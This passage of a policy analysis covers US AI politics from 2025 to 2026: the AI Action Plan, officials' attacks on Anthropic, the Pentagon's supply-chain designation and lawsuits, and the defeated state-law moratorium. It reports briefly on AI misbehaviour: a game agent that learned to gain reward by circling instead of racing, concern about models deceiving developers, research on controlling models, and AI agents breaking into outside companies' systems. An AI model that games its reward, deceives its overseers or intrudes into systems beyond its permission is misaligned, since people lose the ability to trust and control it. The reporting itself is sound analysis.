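| | Keep the diffusion rule's three tiers of countries, with more in the top tier | Absent |
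| | Exclude AI infrastructure from some environmental reviews | Adopted |
| Van Beek, for the Future of Life Institute | Halt development of systems that might escape human control | Absent |
| | Require off-switches in all advanced AI systems | Absent |
| | Require the chips that run the most dangerous models to reveal their location | Partly: officials would explore location checks to enforce export controls |
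| | Have the Labor Department track AI's effect on jobs | Adopted |

Each of the four got one request in full, though this equal result depends partly on which requests are listed. Van Beek also wanted a whistleblower programme for AI companies and a duty to report critical security incidents within 72 hours, and neither is in the plan. Anthropic also wanted better federal statistics on how AI affects the economy, and the plan includes several recommendations on that.

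The Action Plan adopted none of the Future of Life Institute's requests that would have restricted developers. The institute's successful requests gave work to the government, such as collecting data on jobs. Anthropic's success with CAISI also placed no restrictions on developers, since the testing stayed voluntary. Anthropic had argued that officials should first build the capacity to test models, then require tests if evidence showed that models posed critical risks to national security.

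The industry's failures did it less harm. Preemption takes an act of Congress, as Lehane acknowledged in a footnote, so the plan could not have settled it. The Senate had rejected a ban on state AI laws three weeks earlier. Courts were already hearing the copyright disputes, and Trump sided with developers in his speech the day the plan was released, saying they could not be expected to pay for every article or book a model learned from. Van Beek's off-switches might well have needed legislation too, but Trump did not endorse them.

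This pattern fits the expectation that an ally in the White House helps most where he can act alone, but it fits less well with the idea that companies simply got what they asked for. OpenAI wanted to loosen the diffusion rule and Anthropic wanted to tighten parts of it, but the Commerce Department had already decided to drop the rule, as Nvidia wanted. Anthropic got the export restrictions it wanted on Nvidia's H20 chip in April but lost them in July, shortly before the plan came out.

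A match between a request and the plan's text doesn't prove that the request had any effect. Trump had promoted energy production and faster permits since his first day in office, as Anthropic noted approvingly in its submission. The strongest sign of influence is probably in CAISI's tasks. Lehane suggested "reimagining" the AI Safety Institute as a single point of contact for industry that would check foreign models for "back doors or malign influence". In June, Lutnick gave the institute, renamed CAISI, very similar tasks, and the July plan repeats them in nearly the same words. But Biden had already made the institute industry's main contact, and Chinese models were already drawing wide attention after DeepSeek released a strong one, R1, in January.

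Van Beek had advised John Thune, by then the Republican leader in the Senate, for twenty years, and he wrote for a Republican audience. He described runaway AI as a threat to the power of the presidency and presented the whistleblower programme partly as a remedy for "ideological bias". The institute used the administration's vocabulary to make demands far more radical than anything in Biden's order, so this was not a movement retreating to keep its access. The choice of vocabulary presumably changed few of the answers it got.

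### The parts safety advocates wanted

Perhaps the most surprising recommendation is on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model and why it gives the answers it does. The AI Action Plan acknowledged that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and that this makes them hard to predict. It recommended that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious military technology, launch a programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The programme would cover interpretability, control (ways to keep a system within limits even if it behaves badly) and robustness against people who try to trick a model.

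Safety researchers want this work because a model that deceived its developers might otherwise be impossible to catch. The AI Action Plan gives a different reason: if nobody can predict what a system will do, the military can't use it to its full potential where lives are at stake. Both reasons support the same research, and accelerationists have no cause to object to it. The recommendation is therefore better evidence that the two camps' aims overlap than that the administration had come to share the safety movement's fears.

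The case for testing frontier models also rests on national security. American models are the most advanced, so their dangers probably show what adversaries will soon have. CAISI would lead tests of whether models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and federal agencies would try to recruit leading AI researchers to help. This is a clever way to justify testing American products without treating their developers as suspects. But the tests depended on the developers' cooperation, and the AI Action Plan did not specify what officials should do if a model did badly. The plan also left loss of human control off the list of risks to test for, even though it included research on controlling AI.

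The AI Action Plan comes closest to a firm rule on biosecurity. Researchers can order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, and someone might order pieces of a dangerous virus. A careful supplier compares each order with known dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. The plan calls for requiring every institution that receives federal research money to use only suppliers and equipment with such safeguards, and for enforcing this requirement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". It also proposes a way for suppliers to share data, so that a customer turned away by one company could not try another undetected.

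The idea of tying screening to federal research money came from the 2023 order that Trump had revoked. The rule would not cover private buyers who take no federal money, and it would cost AI developers nothing. It would also help regardless of whether a would-be attacker learned from an AI model or a textbook, which may be why people in both camps found it relatively easy to accept.

The AI Action Plan sounded tougher on export controls than the administration had been that month. It called for denying adversaries advanced computing power, and proposed checking the location of chips, monitoring buyers more closely where smuggling was likely, and controlling the components of chipmaking machines as well as the machines themselves. If allies did not follow, America could punish them with tariffs or by extending its controls to foreign products made with American technology. None of this would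 necessarily stop a sale that Trump approved, because the plan did not name the chips that China should be unable to buy.

### How people judged it

The plan won some support from people worried about AI risk. Anthropic welcomed it on the day it came out, called its emphasis on misuse and future risks "appropriate and excellent", and praised its support for CAISI and for research on interpretability and control. Anthropic also wanted leading developers to be required to publish information about their safety tests and how they manage catastrophic risks, ideally under one national standard. It opposed blocking state laws if the federal government failed to act, and it asked the administration to restore export controls on the H20 chip.

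Anthropic is an imperfect representative of the AI safety movement, because it also stood to gain from new power plants and federal contracts. It had an obvious motive to praise the administration, which was its customer and future regulator. But it also opposed the president and one of the industry's most important suppliers by objecting to the H20 decision, which makes its praise a little easier to believe.

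The accelerationists were happier. *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025), a discussion that Andreessen Horowitz published in August, presented the plan as part of a dramatic move from "pause AI" to "win the AI race". This is a fair description of the change in mood, but it exaggerates the old policy, since Biden never adopted a pause and asked the largest developers only for reports. Alliance for the Future, a small accelerationist group, had asked in March for faster, "permissionless" development, meaning development without prior approval from the state, in its *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* (2025). The plan does not require such approval, though it gives federal agencies a good deal more to do than a strict believer in permissionless innovation might like.

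The US Chamber of Commerce also strongly supported the plan (Richards, 2025), and OpenAI (2025) was pleased with the plan's attention to chips, data, talent and energy.

Some of the sharpest criticism came from the right. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies argued in Compact that the plan had made the attempt to build machines that surpass people a state project, so anyone who wanted protection from AI now faced a government working for the other side. He thought workers deserved more than programmes to help them after they lost their jobs. He also backed a proposal for a council that would bring together OSTP and the White House Faith Office. Van Beek had asked for much the same council in March, but the plan did not include it. Toscano agreed with Van Beek on this proposal, but he rejected the label "doomer" and wrote mostly about families, faith and work.

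### What had happened by late 2026

Officials quickly carried out the recommendations that needed only a notice or a memo. On 26 September 2025 OSTP published its request for examples of federal rules that hindered AI, the first action on the plan's list. The Chamber of Commerce and the International Center for Law & Economics (2025), a free-market research group, were among those that replied. Repealing a regulation is harder than collecting complaints, because the agency that wrote it must go through another round of notice and comment.

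That autumn CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which it found less secure than American ones and more likely to repeat the Chinese government's claims. The Commerce Department began setting up the export programme in October, and OMB issued its guidance on "woke AI" in December. In October the Energy Department also moved to streamline the state-by-state processes that slowed new energy projects for AI. OpenAI praised this step in its comments to OSTP.

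The AI Action Plan gave CAISI more jobs than almost any other part of the government, but CAISI did not receive funding to match. Although it kept working with developers, its small budget and rapid turnover of directors left it badly placed to lead the government's evaluations of frontier models or attract top researchers.

The administration then went further than the plan on testing and gave an important part of the work to a different agency. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, Trump authorised the National Security Agency to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models" and to set up a process for developers to submit them voluntarily for review before release. He also called for a clearinghouse, similar to the plan's information-sharing centre, where government and industry would jointly find and fix software vulnerabilities. A national security memorandum four days later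 required rigorous testing of the AI that defence and intelligence agencies use.

Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) described these directives as a turn away from the plan's hands-off approach. The tone did change, and the plan did not mention review before release. But Klare leaves out how much the plan already contained on testing frontier models with their developers' help. Officials who wanted to do more in 2026 could build on a policy that Sacks had signed a year earlier.

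Export controls fared worst. Within five months of publishing a plan to deny adversaries advanced computing power, the administration had approved sales to China of both the H20 and the much stronger H200 chips, contradicting the plan's own reasoning. The plan's provisions on smuggling enforcement and chipmaking components could still help. But on chip sales to China, the issue that mattered most to Anthropic and the China hawks, Trump's decisions had more effect than the plan.

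Interpretability research needed funding over many years, and the plan promised none. The plan called for the next national strategy for AI research to give the field priority, but public comment on that strategy had already closed in May 2025, according to NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*. Research given priority in a strategy still has to compete for money in each agency's budget. The evidence that the administration endorsed interpretability is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it paid for more of it.

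OSTP missed its deadline for a new policy on screening DNA orders less than two weeks after the plan called for stricter enforcement. In May 2025, before the plan appeared, Trump had ordered OSTP to revise or replace Biden's screening policy within 90 days, which gave it until early August.

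## Officials' attacks on safety advocates and Anthropic

In July 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, praised the AI Action Plan. Less than three months later David Sacks, a named author of the plan, accused the company of frightening the public to win regulations that favored it. In February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic is the large laboratory closest to the AI safety movement, so its treatment is the obvious place to look for evidence that the administration put pressure on accelerationists' opponents. But Anthropic also sells to the military, which gave officials reasons to quarrel with it that had little to do with accelerationism.

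### How an accusation raises the cost of advocacy

An official's public accusation has an effect, even though it changes no law, because other people guess what the official might do next. A company that needs an export licence will hesitate to sign a letter with someone the White House has just attacked. Investors start to wonder about investigations. Federal buyers, who can usually choose among several suppliers, have an easy reason to avoid one their superiors have denounced. Supporters outside government also learn whom to target, without any official having to ask them.

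The harm these attacks do depends on the target. A small non-profit funded by two or three foundations could lose most of its budget if one donor is scared off, while a company with thousands of customers can survive losing the government's business. Accusations can also backfire, because a target who looks persecuted may attract allies who never cared much about its cause.

American officials may criticise a company as harshly as they like, but the First Amendment forbids them to use government power to punish it for what it says. Courts therefore have to distinguish officials' criticism from government action, and the same distinction helps in judging what the alliance did for accelerationists.

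### The exchange of October 2025

On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a talk he had given at a conference in Berkeley. He compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair, but Clark argued that people who look closely at today's AI find "true creatures". He expected the technology to go further than almost anyone thought, and he was "deeply afraid".

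Part of Clark's fear was that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. He gave the example of a video game boat that he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had written about at OpenAI in 2016. The boat was supposed to win a race, but it learned to drive in circles through a high-score barrel, setting itself on fire each time, because that earned more points. He thought language models meant to be "helpful" had much the same problem. He also worried that AI tools were starting to write parts of the software used to train their successors.

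His policy requests were much milder than his imagery. He wanted the public to force AI companies, including his own, to share data on jobs and mental health and to publish details about misaligned systems. He did not ask for licences or a pause.

Sacks replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as quoted by Pietsch (2025) in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior adviser on AI, shared one of Sacks's posts and extended the criticism beyond Anthropic to an "AI safety industrial complex" that he said was trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California.

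Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack "perplexing". He said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas and had stated its disagreements factually. He compared the disclosure rules he wanted to the labels on food and medicine, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He also argued that modest rules now would help the industry avoid the kind of restrictive, reactive regulation he thought nuclear power had faced.

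The investor Reid Hoffman then called Anthropic "one of the good guys". Sacks answered that Hoffman was "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump", and Elon Musk endorsed Sacks in one word. In *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, Nolan (2025) notes that Hoffman's firm, Greylock, has invested in Anthropic, and that Hoffman had left Musk's company xAI off his list of responsible laboratories. Sacks's firm, Craft Ventures, also held hundreds of AI investments, so nearly everyone in the argument had a financial stake in AI companies.

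Amodei (2025) published his own reply, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, on 21 October. He did not name Sacks, and he praised recent remarks by JD Vance about maximising AI's benefits and minimising its harms. He listed Anthropic's work for the government, including an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, and cited studies to rebut the charge that Claude was unusually left-wing. He conceded nothing on policy and defended Anthropic's support for California's new AI law.

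Sacks denied that he was targeting the company. When Bloomberg suggested that his criticism had contributed to federal scrutiny of Anthropic, he wrote that "nothing could be further from the truth" and pointed out that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use. He was right about the government's actions at that stage, since Anthropic kept its contracts and the attack consisted entirely of posts.

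### Was Anthropic trying to capture regulation?

Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks was still repeating the charge in August 2026. Vance had made the argument in Paris about incumbents in general, and Sacks applied it to Anthropic, whose positions on particular bills are public.

California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Newsom signed in late September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and protects employees who report dangers. It exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. As with the 2024 bill, the exemption is evidence against the accusation of a plan to crush startups, which are also among Anthropic's most important customers.

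Anthropic opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in the summer of 2025, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. It is hard to hold one company "principally responsible" for state regulation when nearly every Republican senator voted to let it continue. Amodei had also proposed a national transparency standard and said he preferred one federal rule to a patchwork of state laws. Sacks also wanted to avoid a patchwork, but they disagreed about what states should do as long as Congress did not act.

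Sacks has a better case than the one he made in two sentences on X. Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly support Senate Bill 53, and even one such supporter is very useful to legislators who want to show that the industry can accept a law. Most of the leading American AI laboratories are based in California, so a law there has nearly the reach of a national one without a vote in Congress. Anthropic already published safety protocols, so compliance was cheaper for it than for a rival that did not. Legislators can also lower the law's revenue threshold later.

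Anyone who already believed that Anthropic exaggerates danger to get regulation could also read part of Clark's essay as a confession. He wrote that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", predicted that some crisis would surely come, and wanted policy ideas ready for it. He also thought the best approach was to tell far more people what the laboratories were worried about.

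But planning for a crisis is ordinary politics, and the measures Clark listed would mostly have made Anthropic disclose more about itself. "Fear-mongering" also implies that Clark and Amodei did not believe their own warnings. They had been writing about misbehaving AI since 2016, before Anthropic existed, and Vance later conceded that Amodei was earnest. Anthropic's commercial interest is probably clearer in its campaign for chip export controls, which would hold back Chinese developers whose cheap open models compete with Claude. Yet Anthropic had also given up revenue by refusing to sell its services to Chinese-controlled companies.

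Anthropic did lobby for state rules that it could follow more easily than some of its large rivals could, but the evidence that it wanted to shut out startups is weak.

### Two limits in a military contract

In a separate dispute with Anthropic, the government went beyond criticism and took action. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and Pentagon officials raised no security objection to the limits in Anthropic's usage policy.

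In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. Defence officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow the department and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous killing reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

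Both limits were only written terms. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use.

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts. The same month, Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI by democracies. The two men met on 24 February. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the military. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the contract language. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting rules, to make it supply Claude without the limits.

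Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump attacked the "Leftwing nut jobs at Anthropic" on Truth Social and directed every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. On 3 March he formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage. The legal journalist Parloff (2026) called the designation unprecedented.

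Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote the memorandum that justified the decision. He cited Anthropic's refusal to allow all lawful uses of Claude and its ability to change the model's guardrails and weights. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about a sensitive operation, which raised "material doubts" about whether the company might make its software stop working. Media reports that Anthropic gave the court identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

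### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The case under the narrower law, which covers defence procurement, went to Lin in San Francisco. Congress had assigned challenges under the other, a 2018 supply-chain security law, to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit.

In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

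Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August and found that the government had committed "unlawful retaliation". She noted that the government's whole rationale was Michael's four-page memorandum, which he wrote after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. Government lawyers had already conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. They argued instead that Anthropic had lost the government's trust, partly through its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin held that officials could choose another supplier but could not impose sweeping penalties on a company mainly because it had criticised them.

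On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority read the 2018 law as covering the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the law did not require bad motives, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic argued that it had no remote off-switch, but the majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever.

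Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a supplier that openly enforces its terms. She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

By late 2026, Lin had set aside one designation and the other remained. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the Pentagon could continue to remove Claude and bar its use in defence work. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Its lawyers argued that the decision gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C.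 Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

### Punishment or a quarrel over military use?

According to AEI, a conservative think tank, a company must show that its protected speech was a substantial or motivating reason for the harm it suffered to win a retaliation claim. Lin found retaliation. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting more regulation of AI.

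The order of events mostly supports the appeals court. Anthropic had campaigned for AI rules for years while the Pentagon cleared it for secret work and signed the $200 million agreement. Sacks's attack in October 2025 did not end that relationship. The relationship changed when the Pentagon wanted a new contract term, which Hegseth then demanded from every AI supplier. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) made this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought the military could not depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses.

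The size of the penalty is much harder to explain this way. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which would have solved the problem Thayer describes. Hegseth instead tried to cut Anthropic off from every defence contractor, and Trump extended the ban to agencies that have nothing to do with war. Days earlier, Hegseth had also threatened to declare the same product essential to national security. Right after the ban, his department was still pursuing a contract and told Anthropic "we are very close here", which officials who really feared sabotage would not have done.

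The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the D.C. Circuit reviewed only Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, while Lin also reviewed Trump's order and the contractor ban. The dispute seems to have begun as a real disagreement over military use. When Anthropic refused in public, officials decided to punish it as a warning to others. The statements that angered them concerned weapons and surveillance, not California's bills, though Amodei objected to autonomous weapons on safety grounds, arguing that the model was unreliable.

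The Pentagon dispute is weaker evidence of an accelerationist alliance than it first appears, because although Michael belonged to the same White House faction as Sacks, many people who wanted AI to advance quickly took Anthropic's side. Dean Ball, who drafted much of the AI Action Plan, joined a brief supporting the company. So did the Institute for Progress and Roots of Progress, two groups that promote faster technological progress. TechNet (2026) and other technology trade associations argued that the designation burdened the whole industry and threatened their members' freedom of speech.

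### A hoax, a memo and a dinner

By September 2026 Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had joined Amodei in calling for slower AI development, after AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems. Trump responded on 14 September with a burst of posts. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes how Trump grouped fears of AI catastrophe with the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The same day, he told the *All-In* conference by telephone that "the robots will not be taking over".

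Sacks had already described alarm about AI as the product of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. He and his co-hosts suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season. Trump presented the calls for caution as an attempt to sabotage America and his legacy.

A memo that circulated in the White House later that month described effective altruism as a fringe, cultish movement that had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Amodei as one of the people who built its network. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, report that a political adviser to Trump who did not work for the White House wrote it. The adviser accused effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and hypothetical future people over the living. A section on "The Anthropic knot" covered Amodei's sister Daniela, the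 company's president, and her husband, who once led a philanthropy that funded AI safety.

The family ties are real, and Anthropic has said that Amodei sympathises with some of the movement's ideas. But he has denied being a member, and the memo did not directly connect him to its most inflammatory material, on abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds. The memo relied on guilt by association and was aimed at a reader who already disliked Californians and Democrats. A senior official had earlier advised against a meeting between Amodei and Trump, saying "Dario's a little too weird" for the president.

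Within days of the memo, Trump invited Amodei to dinner. Critics of Amodei briefed the president against him a few hours beforehand, according to *AI's man of the moment* (Berkowitz, 2026). Trump told reporters that day, "I'm for, 'Let's go and let's win'" (Constantin, 2026, *Let's go and let's win*). The dinner was on 27 September and was the two men's first one-on-one meeting, according to the Washington Post report quoted in *Trump Dined with the Anthropic CEO* (Goddard, 2026). Two days later Trump signed a voluntary accord on AI with leading companies.

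Trump's statements therefore did not reliably predict his actions. Anthropic did not lose a contract over Sacks's October 2025 posts. The February 2026 ban came from a procurement dispute, and Lin found that even afterwards officials were discussing work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model in several sensitive areas. In September 2026, Trump used his harshest language about AI safety less than two weeks before he had dinner with its best-known corporate advocate. Critics had tried to prevent the dinner.

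The rhetoric may still have made the ban easier. Amodei had been answering claims about left-wing bias four months before Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Sacks and his allies had made the accusation familiar, and Trump used it even though this dispute was about autonomous weapons.

### What the attacks cost

Lost sales are the easiest cost to measure. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the designation could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts. Losing the Pentagon agreement itself cost at most $100 million a year. The company's annual revenue rate rose from $7 billion in October 2025 to more than $100 billion in late September 2026. Revenue might have grown faster without the ban, but the damage was small compared with private demand for Claude. Even at the October 2025 rate, the agreement was worth less than 2 per cent of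 revenue, which helps to explain why Amodei could afford to refuse in February.

Investors worried, but there is little sign that they left. 404 Media read Amodei's October 2025 statement as an attempt to calm them. Six weeks later Tarun Chhabra, the head of national security at Anthropic, described it as the world's fourth most valuable private company. The September 2026 memo caused new anxiety because Anthropic was preparing to go public.

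It is less clear whether the criticism affected Anthropic's hiring. Amodei had responded to complaints about the company's staff by pointing out that it employed Republicans as well as Democrats and had former Trump officials on an advisory council. Almost a year later, people around Trump still thought it employed too many "Biden-era liberals", so any effort to change its hiring had not satisfied them.

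Anthropic kept speaking publicly. Chhabra (2025) testified to a Senate subcommittee seven weeks after Sacks's post, in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, and Amodei's warnings in 2026 were blunter than Clark's essay. The company's tone towards the administration softened in places. In his reply to Sacks, Amodei quoted Vance with approval and stressed shared goals. He partly adopted the administration's vocabulary, which would count against the prediction that the disfavoured side mobilises. But Anthropic did not withdraw its support for state laws or accept the Pentagon's terms.

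Because of the designation, Anthropic also gained allies who had no stake in AI safety rules. The libertarian Cato Institute, the American Civil Liberties Union, 149 former judges, retired military officers and a group of Catholic theologians filed briefs supporting the company. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed one, but only "in their personal capacities".

Other companies have better reason to be cautious. Lin concluded that the government's actions had chilled speech, and the D.C. Circuit then gave officials more room to act. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, called the ruling troubling because it leaves contractors unsure what might get them excluded. A supplier without Anthropic's revenue would probably accept an "all lawful uses" clause and say nothing.

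Much less is known about how the attacks affected the non-profits and researchers who make up most of the AI safety movement. Krishnan and Sacks attacked them as a group, but most had no large government contracts to lose. They are more vulnerable to losing donors, who rarely explain in public why they decline to renew a grant.

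## How Congress, the states and Republican populists limited the alliance

Trump could revoke Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, but preempting a California or New York law generally takes an act of Congress. Preemption is therefore a good test of what accelerationists could get when the president could not act alone. Sacks and other officials pushed for it from 2025 onwards. By late November 2026 Congress had still not passed it, and the preemption bills had come to include duties that accelerationists had spent years opposing.

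### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ban on state AI regulation into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's package of tax and spending cuts. The original wording, in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025), was very broad. For ten years, no state or local government could enforce "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. AI systems included any software, hardware or tool that used AI even in part. An automated decision system was any computation, including ordinary statistical modelling, that produced a score or recommendation and materially influenced a human decision.

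States could still have enforced laws that made AI easier to deploy and general laws, such as fraud statutes, that treated AI like any comparable product. They could not have enforced a law requiring developers to test frontier models. The drafters offered no federal rules to replace the state ones.

House Republicans put the ban on state AI regulation in a tax bill because of the Senate's voting rules. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to get past a filibuster, but a budget bill can pass with a simple majority. The Byrd rule, however, keeps provisions that are not mainly about money out of budget bills. House Republicans may have hoped to satisfy it by placing the ban beside $500 million for AI in the Commerce Department's computer systems, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*. The House passed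 the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia who voted for it, said afterwards that she had not known the ban was there and would have voted no.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a condition on federal money. States that wanted part of a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd rule, accepted this version on 21 June, CFO Dive reported. But Cruz had routed the money through a $42 billion federal broadband programme that many rural states were counting on. Opponents warned that a state might lose its existing broadband grant, and the link to broadband backfired, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025).

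Cruz then needed the support of Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who planned to strike the ban from the bill. Her state's country music industry had won a law against copying singers' voices with AI, and she had campaigned for years for children's safety online. On the last weekend of June, they agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt state laws on both subjects. The exempted laws still could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that technology companies would use this phrase to fight every child-safety law and lawsuit. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect* listed other laws she considered at risk, including limits on rent-setting algorithms and a 1981 Arkansas law against automated sales calls. Cantwell wanted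 to defeat the whole provision and read it as broadly as she could, but the exemption did contain the phrase she objected to.

Blackburn abandoned the deal on the night of 30 June. News From The States' *Changes made to AI moratorium amid bill's vote-a-rama* quotes her calling the language "unacceptable" because it would not let states protect children well enough. Steve Bannon and others had also contacted her office in outrage. She and Cantwell proposed removing the provision, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July.

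### Why the vote was closer than 99 to 1

Probably few of those 99 senators opposed preemption on principle. Even Cruz, who had written the ban, voted to remove it. The one senator who voted to keep it, Thom Tillis of North Carolina, opposed the larger bill and had just announced that he would not seek re-election, so his vote is weak evidence of who supported the ban.

Republicans held 53 Senate seats, and a tie would have left the ban in place, so removing it required four Republican votes if every Democrat voted for removal. News From The States named three Republicans who were likely to oppose the ban: Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Jerry Moran of Kansas. In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Woolf adds Rand Paul of Kentucky. Blackburn and Susan Collins of Maine co-sponsored the amendment. That makes six, though some of them might have accepted the five-year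 version if Blackburn had stood by it.

Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if she had supported it (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). He had an obvious reason to blame her, and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which lobbies for safeguards, told Woolf that everyone had realised the votes weren't there. But Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the ban, also said that only hours earlier the ban had looked as if it might survive. Once the ban was certain to lose, a Republican who voted for it would have annoyed state officials at home and gained nothing.

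Legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had objected to the moratorium on state AI enforcement, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium, for now*. So had labour unions, religious groups, parents whose children had died after online harm, and more than a hundred consumer and children's organisations. AI safety groups lobbied too, but they were a small part of this coalition and could hardly have assembled it themselves. The drafters had united these opponents by writing a ban that covered robocalls, rents and chatbots as well as frontier models.

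The administration was on the losing side. Sacks and Kratsios had backed the pause, which was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Cruz said Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement". But Trump wanted his tax cuts far more than the pause. The Senate passed the whole bill later that day by 51 to 50, with Vance breaking the tie, so losing one more Republican vote over AI would have defeated it.

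### Why populists broke with the White House

Trump's donors and his populist supporters had already quarrelled over skilled immigration. The populists and their allies in the states had at least four separate complaints about AI.

Republican governors mostly defended their own powers. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary, wrote a letter to congressional leaders that 16 other governors signed. The governors endorsed "President Trump's vision of American AI dominance" and objected only to losing the power to protect their citizens. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, made a similar case. She wanted light regulation but pointed out that her legislature had just passed a law to protect children from AI and would not meet again for two years.

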